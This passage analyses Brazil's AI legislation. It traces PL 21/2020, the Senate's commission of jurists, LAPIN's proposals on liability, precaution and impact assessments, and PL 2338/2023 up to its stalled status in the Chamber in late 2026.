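Gastaldo argues that Brazilian businesses have operated under strict liability for decades. Businesses estimate how often their products will cause harm and include the cost in their prices, so that all customers pay a little instead of one victim bearing the whole loss. A fault rule only for AI would exempt one industry from this. LAPIN similarly argued that strict liability had not stopped earlier technologies from spreading.

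This is a good answer for an established company with many customers, but a weaker one for a start-up. A new company with few sales and no accident data cannot easily estimate its losses or spread them, and one large claim could bankrupt it. The clause was still a poor way to help start-ups, because it applied equally to the largest technology company in the country.

The bill could have protected small developers without leaving victims to prove fault. Caitlin Mulholland, another speaker at the Senado Federal hearing, suggested compulsory insurance or a compensation fund. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto describe a 2020 European Parliament proposal that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable but cap compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other significant harm. They criticise the caps, which could leave too little money if a system harmed many people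 at once. For lower-risk systems, the proposal would presume that operators were at fault unless they could prove they had taken proper care. This presumption would have suited a careful start-up reasonably well, since it could defend itself with its own test results and maintenance records, which a victim would struggle to obtain.

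## What happened when the bill reached the Senate?

The Senate already had at least three AI bills when PL 21/2020 arrived from the Chamber. Senator Styvenson Valentim had introduced PL 5.051 and PL 5.691 in 2019, and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo had introduced PL 872 in 2021. On 17 February 2022, two weeks after the Senate formally read the Chamber's bill, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco created the Commission of Jurists to draft a single substitute for PL 5.051, PL 872 and PL 21/2020.

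Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) lists the commission's 18 members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a specialist in data protection law, was its rapporteur. Bruno Bioni, whose organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, had criticised the Chamber's bill in 2021, was also a member. The commission held public hearings, took written submissions, organised an international seminar in June 2022 and studied how 31 OECD countries regulate AI. It delivered its draft on 6 December 2022.

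### LAPIN's submission

In its submission of 30 June 2022, LAPIN welcomed the commission but said there were many questions about its members' diversity and that the commission had little time for such a complex subject. LAPIN cited an open letter from the CDR, whose title describes AI regulation as a cross-cutting subject that needs debate across sectors and disciplines. The point about disciplines was fair, because Pacheco had asked a group of lawyers to write rules for a technology that engineers build and many other professions use.

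LAPIN's first proposal was to add the precautionary principle to the law. Picolo and colleagues distinguish this from prevention, which deals with risks that evidence has already established. Precaution applies when there is too little data to measure a risk. They describe three versions:

- **Weak:** the state may regulate an uncertain risk if it has plausible grounds to expect harm.
- **Moderate:** the state must also act to reduce the uncertainty, for example by having systems investigated and deciding which risks are acceptable.
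- **Strong:** whoever wants to introduce a system must first show that it is safe.

LAPIN recommended the moderate or strong version and thought the European Commission's proposal was an example of the moderate one. The strong version would be hard to apply because developers would have to prove that a system was safe. That would require something close to a calculation of its risks, and LAPIN wanted precaution because current methods cannot calculate AI's risks well enough. If applied strictly, the rule could keep many useful systems off the market.

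LAPIN also proposed a public register of every AI system used in Brazil or on people there. Entries would cover the system's training data, main parameters, human supervision and energy use, as well as the background of the people who built it. LAPIN recognised that this last item could expose sensitive personal data. The register would have been much larger than the database in the European proposal, which covered mainly high-risk systems. A regulator probably could not have kept it accurate, and entries for low-risk systems such as spam filters would probably not have benefited anyone.

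The proposal on explanations was more practical. LAPIN argued that the right explanation depends on who receives it and why. A social media user wondering why they keep seeing disinformation would learn little from the source code, while an expert auditing a facial recognition system might need both the code and the training data. LAPIN drafted an article that would require people affected by a decision to receive an explanation at the same time as the decision. A bank that refused a loan would have to tell the applicant what part the AI system played, which personal data it used, how much weight each criterion had and what could have changed the result. The article also covered decisions that a person made with a system's help, which the LGPD's right to review does not cover.

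The most detailed proposal was an impact assessment in eight steps:

1. Describe the system, its purpose, its data and the people it affects.
2. Check that the purpose is legal.
3. Decide whether outsiders should take part.
4. Identify the risks to fundamental rights, with their probability and severity.
5. Choose safeguards.
6. Check whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same result.
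7. Consult a supervisory authority if a high risk remains.
8. Document the assessment and consider publishing a summary.

LAPIN's draft articles were in places stricter than these steps. The developer or user of a system would have to publish the assessment, except for trade secrets, and repeat it at least once a year. If a high risk remained, they would have to suspend the system until the regulator was satisfied. But the duty to assess would apply only when a system met one of three general conditions, such as monitoring public spaces, and also posed a specific risk, such as discrimination or physical injury.

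LAPIN cited an experiment by Open Loop, a programme supported by Facebook, to show that companies could benefit from AI impact assessments. About ten firms tried one, and all of them became better at identifying and reducing risks. This suggests that assessments are feasible, but the sample was tiny, and firms that join such an experiment are probably more willing than most.

LAPIN wanted a central regulator to coordinate the sectoral agencies so they would not issue scattered or contradictory rules. It also called for bans on facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring. Its draft articles covered only explanations and impact assessments, so the commission would have had to write the rest.

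### From the commission's draft to the Senate's vote

The commission held that Brazil could both protect rights and encourage innovation. Its draft gave everyone who deals with an AI system some basic rights, such as the right to information. People significantly affected by a system got stronger rights, including the right to contest a decision and to have a human intervene. Companies' duties also increased with risk. The draft required impact assessments for high-risk systems and a public database of them, and it banned some uses.

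The Senate draft was stricter on liability than LAPIN had asked for. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, and for other systems the law would presume fault unless they proved otherwise. LAPIN had advised against fixing the rule in advance. The draft also limited each company's strict liability in proportion to its part in the harm, which is similar to the limit LAPIN had criticised in the Chamber's paragraph on consumers.

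Pacheco introduced the draft as a new bill, PL 2338/2023, in May 2023. In August the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine it alongside the older bills. Senado Federal's *1ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) records that the committee had up to 120 days for this work. The committee took almost sixteen months. Senators proposed nearly 200 amendments in committee, and the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, revised the text several times.

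The bill moved much faster at the end. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the committee approved Gomes's substitute text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate agreed that day to treat it as urgent. Senators then filed 45 more amendments and withdrew 14 of them. Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. On 10 December party leaders requested a special debate on the bill, but the Senate passed it that day, with four senators recorded as voting against.

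The Senate's final text had been public for only a few days, and the changes made in those days mattered, so critics of the Chamber's haste in 2021 could have made a similar complaint about the Senate. But the Senate's text developed from a draft that had been public for two years, whereas Canziani's text had a new structure and appeared a day before the vote.

The Senate also archived PL 21/2020 and six other bills, declaring them moot (*prejudicados*) because the new text had superseded them. The Chamber's bill therefore ended without a separate Senate vote on its merits.

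### How the texts differ

The table compares the Chamber's bill, LAPIN's 2022 proposals and the text that the Senate passed.

| | PL 21/2020 | LAPIN's proposals | PL 2338/2023, as passed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rights** | Information about AI in three cases | An explanation with each decision that affects a person's interests | Notice of AI use and protection from discrimination; for high-risk systems, explanation, challenge and human review |
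| **Risk tiers** | None; risk guides whether the state should intervene | Banned uses, a high-risk list and case-by-case analysis | Banned uses, high-risk systems and all others |
| **Impact assessment** | None required | Required for high-risk uses, and repeated every year | Required for high-risk systems |
| **Liability** | A preference for fault | Depends on the type of AI, risk, autonomy and parties | Existing consumer and civil law, with help for victims on the burden of proof |
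| **Regulator** | Existing sectoral bodies | A central body coordinating sectoral ones | The data protection authority, coordinating sectoral bodies |
| **Penalties** | None | No fines in its draft articles, but suspension while a high risk remains | Fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue, capped at R$50 million per violation, and other sanctions |

The liability rules changed the most between the commission's draft and the vote. The Senate dropped strict liability for high-risk systems and left liability to the Consumer Protection Code and the Civil Code. Judges must consider the system's autonomy and risk and the nature of the parties when deciding which rule applies under the Civil Code. These criteria are close to LAPIN's, so the Senate moved towards LAPIN's position on liability by weakening the commission's protection for victims.

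The Senate's text addresses LAPIN's concern about proof. It requires judges to shift the burden of proof if the victim is poorly placed to prove the case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. A job applicant who suspected biased software might then not have to prove how the employer's supplier had trained it. The employer or supplier, which holds the records, would have to answer the claim.

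The Senate followed LAPIN less closely on bans. It prohibited autonomous weapons and social scoring by public authorities, but treated emotion recognition as high-risk. It also prohibited live facial recognition in public spaces, with exceptions that include searching for missing people and recapturing fugitives. The exception for fugitives covers much of what the police would want the technology for, so the ban itself would do little to protect someone misidentified as a fugitive.

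### How much of the change came from civil society?

The commission's report contains direct evidence of influence in at least one case. The commission wrote that continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces, which includes facial recognition, would need a specific federal law because "multiple contributions" had pointed to its high danger. LAPIN's submission was one of those that opposed the practice, although the commission did not credit any particular organisation in its explanation. It also did not propose the permanent ban that LAPIN wanted.

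The link is weaker on copyright. The CDR had argued for a data mining exception, and the commission's draft allowed research institutions, journalists, museums, archives and libraries to mine protected works under certain conditions. The commission said this exception was meant to strike a balance that various contributors had asked for. But the Chamber's bill already had a copyright exception, so the CDR at most helped preserve and define an existing idea.

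The other similarities are weak evidence that LAPIN influenced the commission. LAPIN took its idea of a register from the European proposal, and Senado Federal cites American and European plans as the reason for giving impact assessments their own section. Two groups reading the same foreign documents would probably have reached similar conclusions independently. The commission's members also knew this field well, and LAPIN may have taken some ideas from them. Its chapter on liability cites a book by Filipe Medon, a commission member.

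The draft also drew on sources outside Europe. The commission described structural racism as central to regulating AI in Brazil and adopted definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism. It also proposed a right to have discriminatory bias corrected, which addressed the complaint that the Chamber's principle of non-discrimination provided only for mitigation. Brazilian civil society groups and many academics had pressed this point for years, and it is hard to separate their influence.

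The criticism may have had its largest effect before the commission wrote anything. The open letter against the liability clause reached the Senate in October 2021, and Pacheco created the commission less than four months later. The letter probably made it easier to justify a new draft, but the Senate also had its own bills and reasons to want control of the subject. Later, opponents of strict regulation had influence too. Shortly before the vote, Gomes removed social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list, although LAPIN had warned in 2022 that such systems narrow the information people see.

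Civil society therefore probably helped prevent a quick vote on PL 21/2020 and strengthened some provisions of its replacement. A risk-based bill with impact assessments would likely have emerged anyway, given what Europe was doing.

### Did the Senate need to start again?

After the Senate set up its committee in August 2023, Pedro Ramos, a technology lawyer on the advisory board of an online advertising association, objected in RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* that the commission had never justified writing a new text. The article describes PL 21/2020 as better developed than PL 5.051 and PL 872, with good definitions and a coherent relationship to the LGPD. It suggests that rivalry between the houses or hostility to large technology companies might explain the decision to write a new text.

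The objection is partly right. In its explanatory statement, the commission gives reasons for its own approach but never goes through the Chamber's bill to explain what was wrong with it or why amendments would not have been enough. The Chamber had passed that bill with 413 votes, so the commission should have addressed it directly. But Pacheco had asked the commission to draft a substitute for three bills, and it did. Pacheco then chose to introduce the result as a new bill.

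That choice had a practical advantage for the Senate, which has the final say on amendments to bills that begin there. Under Article 65 of the Constitution, a bill amended by the second house returns to the first, which decides whether to accept the changes. If the Senate had amended PL 21/2020, the Chamber would have had the final say. There is no proof that this advantage was Pacheco's motive, but it makes Ramos's suggestion of rivalry plausible.

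Ramos also undermines the case for keeping the Chamber's text. RedeGN calls PL 21/2020 very broad and says it offers little on bias and nothing on excessive risks, which were among the objections civil society groups had made. Addressing them would have meant adding rights, duties, risk categories and sanctions, leaving little of Canziani's bill except its general principles. The commission did keep some similar ideas, including regulatory sandboxes and codes of practice as a sign of good faith.

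Ramos's stronger objection was that the commission had overcorrected. A long list of obligations and large fines could favour the biggest companies, which can afford to comply. High-risk categories written into the law might become outdated, and a central regulator could come under the influence of the companies it supervised. Ramos added that many industries that use AI had hardly taken part. Ramos proposed public comments on each article, hearings in all five regions of Brazil and an unhurried process, which was close to what civil society had wanted in 2021.

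### Back in the Chamber

The Senate sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, called the first meeting of a special committee for 20 May (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). The committee's chair is Luisa Canziani, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), and its rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba. Canziani wrote the earlier text, which the Senate archived and replaced with PL 2338/2023.

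Before the committee met, Canziani told Congresso em Foco (*Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado*, 2025) that the Chamber wanted a more technical and varied debate that included developers and business. Under the work plan, panels were to have a balance of views. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. This process was much more open than the one that led to the 2021 vote.

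It has also been much slower. In June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished the report. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that Motta also wanted an understanding with the Senate first. This makes sense because, under Article 65, the Senate could reject the Chamber's changes. By mid-July, Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

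Ribeiro remained rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). There were no reports of a Chamber vote by early December 2026. The Senate's text of December 2024 is therefore the last version either house has approved, and Brazil still has no general law on AI more than five years after the Chamber passed PL 21/2020.
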